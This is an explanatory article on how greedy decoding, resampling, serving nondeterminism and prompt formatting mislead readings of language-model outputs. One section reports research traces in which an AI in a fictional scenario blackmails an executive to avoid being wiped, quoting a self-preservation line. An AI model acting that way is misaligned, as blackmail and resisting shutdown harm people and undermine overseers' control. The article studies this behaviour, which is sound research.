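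The small models they trained behaved much like this. With greedy decoding, only 5.48% of walks reached the goal, fewer than the 20% expected from choosing a branch at random. In a variant whose training walks sometimes included wrong branches, success was near zero at temperature 0 and about 72% at temperature 1. But walks at temperature 1 still averaged 67.4 tokens, compared with 24.6 for a perfect learner. Raising the temperature got the model out of the loop but didn't correct what it had learned, so Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap.

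Even tiny errors in a model's probabilities can make greedy decoding misleading. In another version, the training walks were equally likely to take each of the five branches, and the model learned probabilities close to the correct 0.2. However, it tended to give slightly higher probabilities to the same branches from one visit to the junction to the next. Greedy decoding kept taking those branches and reached the goal in 44% of walks, compared with about 99% at every positive temperature tested. A researcher who saw only the greedy walks would infer that the model strongly preferred one or two branches, when its probabilities were nearly equal.

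Pipis and colleagues also tested how repetition feeds itself. They replaced one training example in a thousand with a walk that looped forever. The probability of jumping back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued, whereas without those examples it stayed roughly constant. In real reasoning models, they likewise found that next-token probabilities looked fairly normal at the start of a loop and became more and more concentrated as it went on. The artificial task shows that these mechanisms can cause loops, but how much each contributes in real models is still unclear. (Loops can also build up across the turns of a conversation, which a later section covers.)

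### Finding the tokens that change the outcome

Resampling is the most direct way to find the paths that a single output hides. A researcher keeps only the beginning of a text and has the model write many new continuations. Repeating this from different points shows where the outcome became settled.

Bigelow and colleagues used resampling to look for forking tokens, single tokens whose replacement by another likely token leads to a very different outcome. They first had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answer a question step by step with greedy decoding. At every position in the answer, they took up to ten candidate tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They used a second model to extract the final answers, which gave them a distribution of answers for every position, and then used a statistical test to look for abrupt changes between positions. The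 method needs about a million tokens per question, so they used only about 30 questions for each of seven tasks.

| Task | Answers with at least one abrupt change |
|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through several flips | 0% |
| Writing a story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| Mathematics word problems, free answer | 27% |
| Mathematics word problems, multiple choice | 30% |
| Questions that require combining several facts | 32% |
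| Multiple-choice exam questions in many subjects | 43% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |

With 30 questions per task, each percentage could be off by up to about 18 points, but the difference between the top and bottom of the table is too large to be due to chance.

One question required identifying an American actress from her date of birth. Among continuations from the start, the most common final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At the 34th token, the greedy answer named Mia Sara, who was born on the same day of a different year, and nearly all continuations from then on ended with her. The model's confidence in its answer was about 40% when measured at the first token and about 100% at the last, so the greedy answer appeared certain even though it was wrong.

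Forking tokens need not carry much meaning. In one word problem, the most likely final answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by". Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the probability that a sampled answer would contain no token that greatly changed the distribution of final answers. This probability averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. It can be this low even when such tokens are rare. If each of 80 tokens has a 2% chance of being one, only 20% of answers avoid them all. Even the coin task averaged 20%, although its greedy answers contained no abrupt changes. A test along one path cannot detect abrupt changes on the branches leading off it.

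These results are good evidence that forking tokens exist, but weaker evidence of how common they are, because they come from one older model and the analysis weights each sampled continuation by its probability. If the continuations came from unbiased sampling, their frequencies already reflect those probabilities, so the weighting would exaggerate the likelier continuations. Some changes that appear abrupt may therefore be more gradual in the model's own distribution.

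### Resampling sentences in a reasoning trace

People often read a reasoning trace as an explanation of why the model gave its answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested such readings by resampling whole sentences. Their main case is a fictional scenario in which an AI system called Alex reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe Alex that afternoon. Some traces end in blackmail, and some of those contain sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". A reader of one of these traces could easily conclude that a drive for self-preservation caused the blackmail.

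For each of four open reasoning models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail. They cut each trace just before a given sentence and sampled 100 continuations. They compared the outcomes when a sentence with a different meaning replaced the original and when the original stayed. Models often brought the same idea back a few sentences later, so the researchers also kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the trace.

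Self-preservation sentences were the easiest to remove, taking only about one to four attempts, and removing them had very little effect on the outcome. The effect, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, was between about 0.001 and 0.003. For a yes-or-no outcome with even odds, that would correspond to a shift of roughly two to four percentage points. Removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. This difference appeared only when the researchers kept the removed idea from coming back. When they replaced a sentence just once, all kinds of sentence looked about equally important.

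The result casts doubt on the obvious reading of these traces, but it does not rule out self-preservation as a cause. Self-preservation could influence the model's choices without appearing in a separate sentence, and Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding. They studied one scenario and started from traces that already ended in blackmail. They also sampled at temperature 0.7 with top-p at 0.95, so the effects they measured might differ under unbiased sampling.

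Editing a trace by hand is a poor substitute for resampling. Macar and colleagues inserted sentences meant to discourage blackmail, for example by expressing doubt. When they wrote the sentences themselves or took them from other traces, the models often ignored or overrode them, and the blackmail rate usually changed little. When they used similar sentences that the model itself had generated at that point, the effects were much larger, and for some traces blackmail disappeared entirely. An experiment that used only handwritten edits could therefore wrongly suggest that a model's reasoning has little influence on its actions.

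### What a single trace can show

A single trace proves that the model can produce that text with that prompt and those settings. A blackmail plan in the text is reason enough to investigate, even if the model rarely produces one. A trace can also reveal specific mistakes, such as a wrong date of birth.

A single trace gives almost no information about how often a behaviour occurs. If it appears in 5% of runs, 95% of traces will not contain it, and a trace that contains it looks the same whether the rate is 5% or 95%. With greedy decoding, the trace may not resemble the model's usual reasoning, as the looping examples show.

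A single trace also cannot reliably show which sentence led to the model's decision. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to invite job applicants to an interview. Traces containing the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence had a minuscule effect because the earlier text had already settled the decision. Resampling showed that descriptions of the applicant as overqualified were among the statements that pushed the model towards rejection.

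Some influences don't appear in the trace. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions along with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint raised the frequency of that answer by at least ten percentage points, and for each they chose one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added the first few sentences of that trace to a prompt without the hint, sampled 100 continuations, and repeated this with more and more of the trace. The hinted answer usually became gradually more common as they included more sentences. The hint had therefore influenced many small steps, such as which fact the model recalled next and whether it reconsidered. The word "Wait", which often marks a change of mind, appeared 30% less often in hinted traces. A reader would probably not find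 a single sentence where the reasoning went wrong.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee identical output

Greedy decoding often follows different paths from the same prompt, even though in theory it should always follow the same one. This starts with rounding, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order of additions can therefore change a sum. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each result rounds down to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A language model adds up very long lists of numbers to compute each token's score, so adding them in a different order can slightly change the scores.

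A user who sends the same prompt twice can get different results mainly because the load on the server varies, according to a passage that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. To save time, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch, so the batch size depends on how many requests other people send. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that the batch size affects how the software splits long sums into blocks, and therefore the order of the additions. Many people had instead blamed the processors, which perform many calculations at once and might finish them in a different order each time. But Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that repeatedly multiplying the same two tables of numbers on one graphics processor gives exactly the same result each time.

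These differences are usually too small to matter unless two tokens are nearly tied. *Stochastic CHAOS* gives the example of a recipe that calls for "sugar, flour, and", where "eggs" has a probability of 0.500 and "butter" 0.499. A tiny change in the scores can reverse their order, so that greedy decoding picks "butter" instead. Every later token depends on that choice, so a rounding difference can lead to a different recipe.

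Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed. On some tasks, accuracy differed by 5 to 15 percentage points between a model's best and worst runs. On 100 college mathematics questions with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o never produced the same text in all ten runs of a question, and it gave the same final answer all ten times for only half of the questions. Its median accuracy was 69%. It got 44% of the questions right in every run and 88% right in at least one, so a single run does not reliably show which questions the model can answer.

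Longer outputs tended to vary more, probably because they contain more near ties. When Atil and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, its results were identical every time. The hosted version had produced the same text all ten times for 0% to 86% of questions, depending on the task. This supports the explanation that the serving system causes the variation, although the researchers could not inspect the hosted systems directly.

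Newer measurements suggest that variation at temperature 0 differs greatly between services. Messina and Scotta (2026), in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*, expressed this variation as a temperature. They sent GPT-4.1-nano 200 questions 100 times each at temperature 0, limited the answers to 32 tokens, and recorded how often the most common answer to each question appeared. They then looked for the temperature at which a small reference model on a stable system varied by about the same amount. One reference model gave 0.05 and another 0.10, averaging 0.075. Estimates from only 30 questions were 0.065 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.015 for Grok 3 mini and 0 for Claude Sonnet 4, which gave the same answer every time it was asked a given question. These estimates are rough, since the choice of reference model alone can double them, and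 longer answers might have revealed variation in Claude's output too.

Variation between reruns at temperature 0 is not a substitute for sampling. At a temperature of 0.075, a token half as probable as the leading one would replace it only about once in 10,000 draws. The reruns therefore reveal alternatives where tokens are nearly tied, but leave almost all other paths hidden. Identical reruns show that a system is repeatable, but its output may still be unrepresentative. Software such as SGLang can now keep the order of additions the same whatever the batch size, although it runs more slowly when it does. The twelve-token phrase would then appear in every greedy rerun, however busy the server was, but would still make up only 1.4% of unbiased samples.

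## How prompt wording and answer format supply a pattern

Unbiased sampling removes the distortions described so far, but only for one prompt at a time. Changing a word, an answer option or a colon in the prompt changes the output distribution, so a pattern that comes from the prompt still appears at temperature 1, across a thousand samples, and in the probabilities themselves.

A prompt can supply a pattern in four main ways. Its template can set the genre and sentence form, and its list of options can limit the model's answers. The order and labels of the options can make some more likely to be chosen regardless of their content, and punctuation and layout can shift the probabilities of the answers.

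### Templates and surrounding sentences

A template is a fixed prompt sentence with a slot for different items. Suppose a researcher inserts the names of fifty Italian towns into "Every traveller should see ___ first because". The model will probably continue nearly every sentence with a reason to visit, in the tone of a guidebook. It does so because the template opens like a guidebook and ends with "because", so even a town that the model rarely recommends receives praise. A researcher who overlooked the wording might conclude that the model tends to praise Italian towns. The template "The main drawback of visiting ___ is" would have produced fifty complaints about the same towns.

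Templates affect one-word answers too. Researchers often measure gender stereotypes by having a model choose a pronoun for a person whose gender the sentence leaves open. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding one sentence changes such measurements. They gave five open models 360 templates, such as "The technician told the customer BLANK could pay in cash", and had them fill the blank with a masculine or feminine pronoun. In another condition, they put the sentence "The technician told the customer she had finished the repair" before the same template. "She" refers to the technician, so the added sentence contains no information about the customer's gender.

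Without the added sentence, the choices of four of the five models correlated with human ratings of how feminine each role is. A researcher would normally take this as evidence that the models had absorbed gender stereotypes. With the added sentence, these correlations disappeared in every model except Llama 3.1, where the correlation was weaker and appeared only when the added pronoun was masculine. In most models, the gender of the irrelevant pronoun became the best predictor of the answer, and the models tended to repeat it. Unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" generally had a much smaller effect.

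Kumar and colleagues also tested whether a simple habit of repeating pronouns could explain the results. They paired the templates and used each sentence in a pair as context for the other. They then compared how the two pronouns were related in each order, after subtracting any change in how often each pronoun was feminine. Some dependence on order remained in 19% of pairs for Qwen 2.5 and 52% for Phi-4, with the other models in between. For these pairs, they argue, the model has no fixed bias that the context merely shifts. These percentages are harder to interpret than the lost correlations because they also depend on which pronoun the prompt lists first. For gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, more than a quarter of pairs showed the dependence when the prompt listed the masculine pronoun first, but only 3% did when it listed the feminine one first.

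The study weakens the claim that these models apply stable stereotypes to occupations, since one irrelevant pronoun was enough to hide them. However, the models may have misread some sentences. When Kumar and colleagues asked which of the two people the blank referred to, the models answered correctly only 45% to 74% of the time. Confusing the customer with the technician could lead a model to reuse the technician's pronoun. The study's temperature setting of 0.5 also exaggerated any preference for one pronoun, turning a 60–40 split in the model's probabilities into about 69–31. The largest model tested had about 22 billion parameters, and larger ones may distinguish the two people better.

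### Lists of permitted answers

An option list excludes every answer that is not on it. Suppose a model that can answer freely replies "It depends" 90% of the time, "Florence" 6% and "Rome" 4%. If a researcher allows only the two cities and their ratio stays the same, the model will choose Florence 60% of the time. She would report a moderate preference for Florence, although the model named either city in only 10% of its free answers. The ratio may also change, because adding the options changes the prompt.

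Political questionnaires provided an early demonstration. The Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz, uses 62 propositions to place people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Each proposition has four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 papers that had given the test to language models, 10 of which used prompts meant to make the model pick an option.

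Röttger and colleagues gave the test to ten models of the time, including versions of Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, at temperature 0. They first listed the four options without requiring the models to choose one. Four of the models, including both versions of GPT-4, never did. The model that chose most often, a version of Mistral 7B, did so for 75.8% of the propositions. Of 100 answers without a valid choice, 95 included a statement that the model could not express an opinion, and 63 included arguments for both sides.

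They then tried increasingly forceful instructions, ending with a warning that the user would lose a job and a grandmother if the model did not comply. GPT-3.5 complied with most of these instructions, while GPT-4 hardly ever did. The Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt mentioned bad consequences. A comparison of these models' politics would therefore partly measure how they react to pressure.

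The question's wording also mattered. Röttger and colleagues compared ten paraphrases of the opening question on GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, the two models that complied best. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions and Mistral to 14. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when the prompt asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when the prompt asked for its "view". For both models, changing the paraphrase could shift the overall result by more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test.

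In the last experiment, the models wrote free text about each proposition, such as a blog post, instead of choosing from a list of options. The prompt still told them to take a clear side. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in the multiple-choice version to mostly disagreeing in free text on 19 propositions, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched in the other direction on any proposition. By the test's scoring, about two thirds of GPT-3.5's changes on economic questions were from left to right, and most changes on social questions were towards the libertarian side.

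Every change was from agreement to disagreement, so the political direction of the shift depends on how the test words its propositions. A tendency to agree with short statements, or to argue against them in essays, could produce the whole shift. The shift is therefore not good evidence that the models are really further to the right.

These results weakened the claims that a model has a precise position on the compass and that a forced choice reveals views that would otherwise stay hidden. The broad direction was more stable. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the compass under all ten multiple-choice paraphrases, and some propositions received the same answer however the researchers asked. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still uses the test, partly because earlier research found that different questionnaires place models on the same side. But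 it limits its conclusions to positions on this test, which the method can support.

A single missing option can also create a pattern in newer models. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had GPT-4o compare the value of saving lives in pairs of countries, drawn from a list of 11. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the model favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale that included "No preference", it chose that option in every comparison, even at temperature 1. This weakened an earlier claim, based on forced choices, that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on nationality. The neutral answer could still be a trained response that hides a slight lean. (A later section discusses the preference rankings that researchers fit to such choices.)

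### Order and labels

Suppose a model picks the first of two options 80% of the time, whatever the options are. A researcher asks it which Italian city to visit, always lists Florence before Rome, and counts about 80 Florences in 100 unbiased samples. If she had listed Rome first, she would have counted about 80 Romes. If she uses each order 50 times, she should expect 40 Florences when Florence is listed first and 10 when Rome is. That makes 50 in total, so the apparent preference for Florence disappears.

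She cannot tell from the total of 50 why the answers are evenly split, because a model whose answers were random regardless of order would also produce about 50 Florences. She can tell the two models apart by looking at each order separately. Florence's share changes from 80% to 20% for the model affected by order and stays at 50% for the random one.

Balancing can also hide part of a real preference. Suppose another model would choose Florence 60% of the time if order had no effect, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If being first multiplies an option's odds by 4, as in the first example, Florence's odds are 6 to 1 when it comes first and 0.375 to 1 when it comes second.

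| Model and setting | Florence's share when listed first | Florence's share when listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference, T = 1 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| 60% preference for Florence, T = 1 | 86% | 27% | 56% |
| 60% preference for Florence, greedy | 100% | 0% | 50% |

At temperature 1, the average over both orders is 56%, slightly below the true 60%. With greedy decoding, the model always picks the first option, so averaging over both orders hides the preference completely. Averaging the log odds at temperature 1 would recover the 60%, but only if being first has the same effect on both cities.

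In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) measured such effects in 43 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They used 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau survey covering topics such as sex, health insurance and income. They read the probabilities of the answer letters directly, so sampling could not have caused the results. They compared these results with the real answers of about 3.2 million people.

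With the answers in their original order, the models differed greatly in how evenly they spread their probability, but the question made little difference. Americans divide almost equally on the question about sex, while most answer no when asked whether they have given birth in the past year, yet a given model spread its probability about as evenly on one question as on the other. All the models had a substantial bias towards the answer labelled A, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. The bias remained when the researchers moved the A to other positions in the list, so the letter itself mattered.

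Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all possible orders, or over a sample when there were too many. The base models' averages were almost perfectly even on every question, and the differences between large and small models disappeared. Chat models varied more from question to question, but their averages were also closer to an even split than to the census. GPT-4 matched the census best, but its answers were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

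An even average is weak evidence that a model assigns equal probability to all answers. A model that always chose A would also have an even average, because each answer would be labelled A equally often. The averages do show that the differences between base models when the answers were in their original order came mostly from letters and positions.

The finding that weakened most was about which groups the models represent. In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues reported that base models' opinions were closest to those of lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans, and that models poorly reflected people over 65 and widowed people. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that the groups closest to the base models had spread their answers in those surveys most evenly across the options, while the poorly reflected groups had spread theirs least evenly.

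A model that splits its answers evenly will look similar to any group that does the same. Suppose a model answers yes 50% of the time, one group answers yes 55% of the time, and another answers yes 90% of the time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's answers is 0.005 for the first group and 0.51 for the second, so by this measure the model represents the first group about a hundred times better. The divergence would be just as small if the first group had answered yes 45% of the time, so the model has not captured which way that group leans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in opinion surveys with thousands of questions.

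The same problem appears in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), which had models represent different countries on six cultural scales. Nearly all the results fell close together near the middle, so a country whose people also score near the middle will seem well represented. The study therefore introduced a measure that accounts for this clustering.

Khan and colleagues tested whether scores for cultural values survive changes of format in five larger chat models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. They took 180 questions from international opinion surveys, all with four-point answer scales, and converted the answers to scores between 0 and 1. In one test they reversed the order of the options, and in another they changed whether the model had to answer with a number or the full text of an option. All the models' answers changed significantly. The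 shifts were often larger than 0.114, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the human data. A report that a model's values are closest to a certain country's could therefore depend on which end of the scale came first.

They also tested values indirectly, by having the models judge cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the results on three of six cultural dimensions. Casting the model as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach also changed the results on three. Scores for power distance, the acceptance of hierarchy, hardly changed in any test. A researcher who had studied only power distance could therefore have reported that the method was reliable.

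Format effects can be smaller than the differences a researcher wants to study. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) compared several ways of presenting survey options to Llama, OLMo and Qwen models. Adding labels to the options or reversing their order changed the study's measures, but usually by less than switching models did.

Some preferences also persist when the order of the options changes. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) had six commercial models, including GPT-5, plan stories by choosing 20 constraints from a list of 200. The list contained 50 constraints each on style, character, events and setting, and the researchers shuffled it for every run. The models chose style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints. The preference for style stayed about the same whether the instructions were neutral or emphasised quality or creativity. Emphasising creativity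 did make the models choose setting more often, and events and character less often.

The order of the list cannot explain the preference for style, but the wording of the constraints might. Style constraints could also be easier to combine, which would matter because the models had to explain how their choices fitted together. In another version, the prompt showed the four headings and required five constraints from each, so the preference for style could not appear.

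### Punctuation and layout

Changing a prompt's formatting can change the results even when its wording, options and order stay the same. Colons, line breaks and capital letters tend to occur in particular kinds of document in a model's training data, so changing them can change what the model predicts next. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured the effect on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks. They kept the instructions and worked examples the same and varied only details such as separators, spaces, capital letters and numbering style.

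Researchers tried ten plausible prompt formats for each task and calculated the difference in accuracy between the best and worst. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points across Llama 2 and Falcon models of several sizes, and the largest difference for Llama 2 13B was 76 points. In one task, the model had to identify the type of stereotype in a short passage. Replacing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4% to 83%. In another task, writing the labels in lower case instead of capitals raised accuracy from 61% to 71%.

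Larger models were also sensitive to format. Sclar and colleagues searched 320 formats and found a median gap between the best and worst of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 and 17.1 points for Llama 2 70B. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the researchers scored the two models differently. Neither figure can be compared with the 7.5 points, because the gap tends to grow with the number of formats tried.

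Sclar and colleagues concluded that many comparisons between models were unreliable. Which model appeared better at a task could depend on a formatting detail as small as a colon. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B led by at least two points in one format, the other led by at least two points in another format 14% of the time. In about three quarters of these reversals, both results were statistically significant. A format that suited one model often did not suit another, so using the same format for both did not make the comparison fair.

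### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how researchers score answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities of the listed answers without letting the model write a reply. If the template tells the model to reply "I have chosen option B", the next token is almost certain to be "I". Scoring the four answer letters at that position means comparing tiny probabilities that may have little to do with what the model would write. Other rigid methods check for an exact string and reject correct answers that are worded differently.

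Hua and colleagues tested seven chat models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 templates each. They used greedy decoding and scored the answers in two ways. One was the usual rigid method, and the other used Gemini 2.0 Flash as a judge of whether the answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma 2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates with rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 0.17, or 17 points, with the judge, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

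The models' ranking also became more stable. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates for the same four open models, where 1 means that every template ranked the models in the same order.

| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

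On the mathematics benchmark MATH, the correlation was 0.96 with both the rigid scorer and the judge, because the rigid scorer could already recognise different ways of writing the same expression. This supports the argument that poor scoring rules cause the problem, since a well-designed rule performed as well as the judge.

The objection probably applies to part of what Sclar and colleagues found. When Hua and colleagues tested the older Llama 2 7B Chat, scoring with the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14 points to 1.8. Sclar and colleagues had also noticed that the scoring method mattered. A single format change shifted accuracy by at least five points in 24% of cases when they required an exact match at the start of the answer, and in 11% when they compared the probabilities of the valid answers. If Hua and colleagues are right, the second method is also too rigid, so even the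 11% could be an overestimate.

This result is strong evidence about average accuracy on questions that have correct answers, but weaker evidence about individual answers, which can change without affecting the average. For example, if a new template makes a model fail ten questions it used to answer correctly and succeed on ten it used to fail, its accuracy stays the same. Human checkers marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. Whether the model answered correctly was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% of the GPQA questions. Even the ranking of the four models on GPQA remained fairly unstable, with a correlation of 0.50.

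The experiment also kept the options in the same order while changing the instructions and labels across its 12 templates, so a model that tended to choose the first option could have looked perfectly stable. A judge that compares answers with a correct one cannot be used to resolve disputes about surveys, because survey questions have no correct answers.

Scoring errors are also unlikely to explain several of the effects described above. Röttger and colleagues used a model to classify the free-text answers about politics, and its classifications agreed with human ones in at least 99% of the cases they checked. In the pronoun study, more than 99.5% of the answers were valid pronouns, so a scorer had almost nothing to misread. The census study is more vulnerable to scoring errors because it relied on the probabilities of single letters, and a chat model's written answers might have been different.

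Hua and colleagues' results suggest that small changes in wording and layout affect the benchmark accuracy of newer chat models much less than the older figures implied. However, order, missing options and surrounding text still had large effects on the opinions and values expressed by models from 2024 and 2025. Rigid scoring can be the right choice when the claim is about a model's behaviour. If a company's software accepts only a single letter, a correct answer in a full sentence will make it fail, and the company needs to know which prompts produce such answers.

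## Case study: models asked to define an empty string

The effect of a template is easiest to see when its slot contains nothing meaningful, because the output must then come from the rest of the prompt, the decoder or the general patterns of text the model learned in training. In *Mapping the semantic void* (2023), Matthew Watkins asked a language model to define points that correspond to no word. He later asked other models to define a pair of quotation marks with nothing between them. The models produced fluent dictionary definitions, many of them about people who do not belong to a particular church.

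### Points that are not words

A model cannot calculate with words directly, so it first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. GPT-J, an older open base model, has 50,257 tokens. Each embedding is a list of 4,096 numbers, which can be read as the coordinates of a point in 4,096-dimensional space. The centroid is the average of all the embeddings, and 95% of GPT-J's tokens lie between 0.9 and 1.1 units from it.

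A researcher with access to the model can also give it an embedding that belongs to no token. While studying how GPT-J represents spelling, Watkins noticed that definitions broke down when he moved a token's embedding. As he moved " hatred" further in one direction, its definition changed from a strong feeling of dislike to "a person who is not a member of a particular group". He then inserted random points into the template "A typical definition of '…' is", followed by an opening quotation mark.

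He drew 100 points at each of 112 distances from the centroid, from 0.018 to about 22,000. That makes 11,200 definitions, although the post also gives a total of 6,000. He searched the definitions for keywords and charted how often each theme appeared.

| Distance from the centroid | Common definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 (the centroid itself) | a person who is not a member of a group |
| About 0.5 | a person who is a member of a group or organization |
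| About 1, where the real tokens lie | group members, people with authority, states of being, the ability to do something |
| About 2 to 200 | small, round, flat or pointed things, holes, cloth, animals, royalty, religious groups |
| Above 500 | members of a group with a common characteristic |

Watkins tentatively described this as a crude and bizarre ontology (a scheme of the kinds of things that exist), arranged in layers around the centroid. He said he did not know what it meant and invited explanations.

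*What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024) extended the experiment to sixteen base models, including GPT-J and versions of GPT-2, Pythia, Mistral, OpenLLaMa and StableLM, using 50 random points at each distance. Many definitions recurred word for word. "A person who is not a member of the clergy" appeared in nine of the models. Eight produced the same sentence with the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints in place of the clergy.

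Watkins also gave the models a prompt with no artificial points: "A typical definition of '' would be '". He would have predicted a definition of emptiness, silence or absence, but thirteen of the sixteen models defined a person by membership of something. Seven used "a member" and six used "not a member". Two Pythia models named the Latter-day Saints, while GPT-2-xl and one OpenLLaMa model named the clergy. The base version of GPT-4, which a colleague had access to, did too.

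### Which answers were greedy

Watkins states that he used greedy decoding for the sixteen models' definitions of the centroid and the empty string. GPT-4 answered at temperatures of 0, 0.33 and 0.5. He gives no temperature for the random points, but his raw results suggest that he decoded those greedily too. In *OpenLLaMa-3b*, his list of one model's outputs, all 50 points at distance 0.01 produced the same loop, "is a person who is a person who is", and the 50 at distance 0.1 produced only three different texts. Sampled texts would agree this closely only if nearly every token had a probability close to 1. Watkins also commented that points very close together would certainly produce the same definition, which sampling can't guarantee.

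The 100 definitions at a given distance therefore probably come from 100 different prompts, each answered once with greedy decoding. The charts show how many random points produce a theme under greedy decoding, but not how probable the theme is at any of those points.

Greedy decoding can also make gradual changes look abrupt. In *Mapping the semantic void II*, Watkins moved in a straight line from the centroid through a real token's embedding and recorded the temperature-0 definitions along it. On the line through " broccoli", GPT-J first defined the point as a person outside a group, then, between distances 0.512 and 0.526, as "a person who is a member of the British Royal Family". After that, it described a vegetable or plant until distance 145.4, where the definitions switched back to members of groups within a distance of less than 0.05.

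Watkins found similarly hard borders on the lines between pairs of tokens, such as " broccoli" and " transistor". But the probabilities could be changing smoothly, because a tiny change is enough to switch the greedy definition where two tokens are nearly tied, as with the eggs and butter in the recipe. (A third post, *Mapping the semantic void III*, covers random displacements of tokens and of artificial points.)

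### The low-temperature explanation

A commenter on *What’s up with all the non-Mormons?* suspected that low temperature caused many of these definitions. Each word is likely given the words before it, even though the complete definition is strangely specific. "A person who is not a member" is vague enough to begin many definitions. After "a member of the", the commenter considered "Church" and "Communist Party" obvious continuations. After "the Church of", "England" is likely, and "Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints" is one of the few alternatives.

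The table illustrates this with invented probabilities. Each phrase counts as a single step and is assumed to be the most probable option at that point.

| Next words | Probability of this step | Probability of the text so far |
|---|---|---|
| a person | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| who is | 0.60 | 0.21 |
| not | 0.40 | 0.084 |
| a member of | 0.45 | 0.038 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.019 |
| Church | 0.15 | 0.0028 |
| of | 0.70 | 0.0020 |
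| Jesus Christ | 0.50 | 0.0010 |
| of Latter-day Saints | 0.98 | 0.0010 |

Greedy decoding would give this definition every time, but only about one in a thousand unbiased samples would contain it. The last step is nearly certain because few other phrases fit, so the model completes a very specific name even though it had no strong tendency to mention that name at the start.

The commenter pointed out that the church has asked since 2018 for its members to be called "members of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints". That request cannot have affected GPT-2's results, because OpenAI collected the model's training text before 2018. But the church's full name is much older and would have followed "a member of the" in earlier texts too.

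The commenter predicted that, if this explanation is right, sampling at temperature 1 should produce a much more representative set of definitions. No one appears to have published that test, although a few thousand samples from one of the open Pythia models would be enough. The prediction would hold if one sample in a thousand named the Latter-day Saints, whereas a rate of one in five would mean that the model has a strong tendency to give this answer to this prompt, which the decoder did not cause.

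The explanation also fits the earlier finding that low temperature can favour generic openings, since "a person who is" can begin thousands of definitions. This connection is an inference, because no one has compared the probabilities of the complete definitions.

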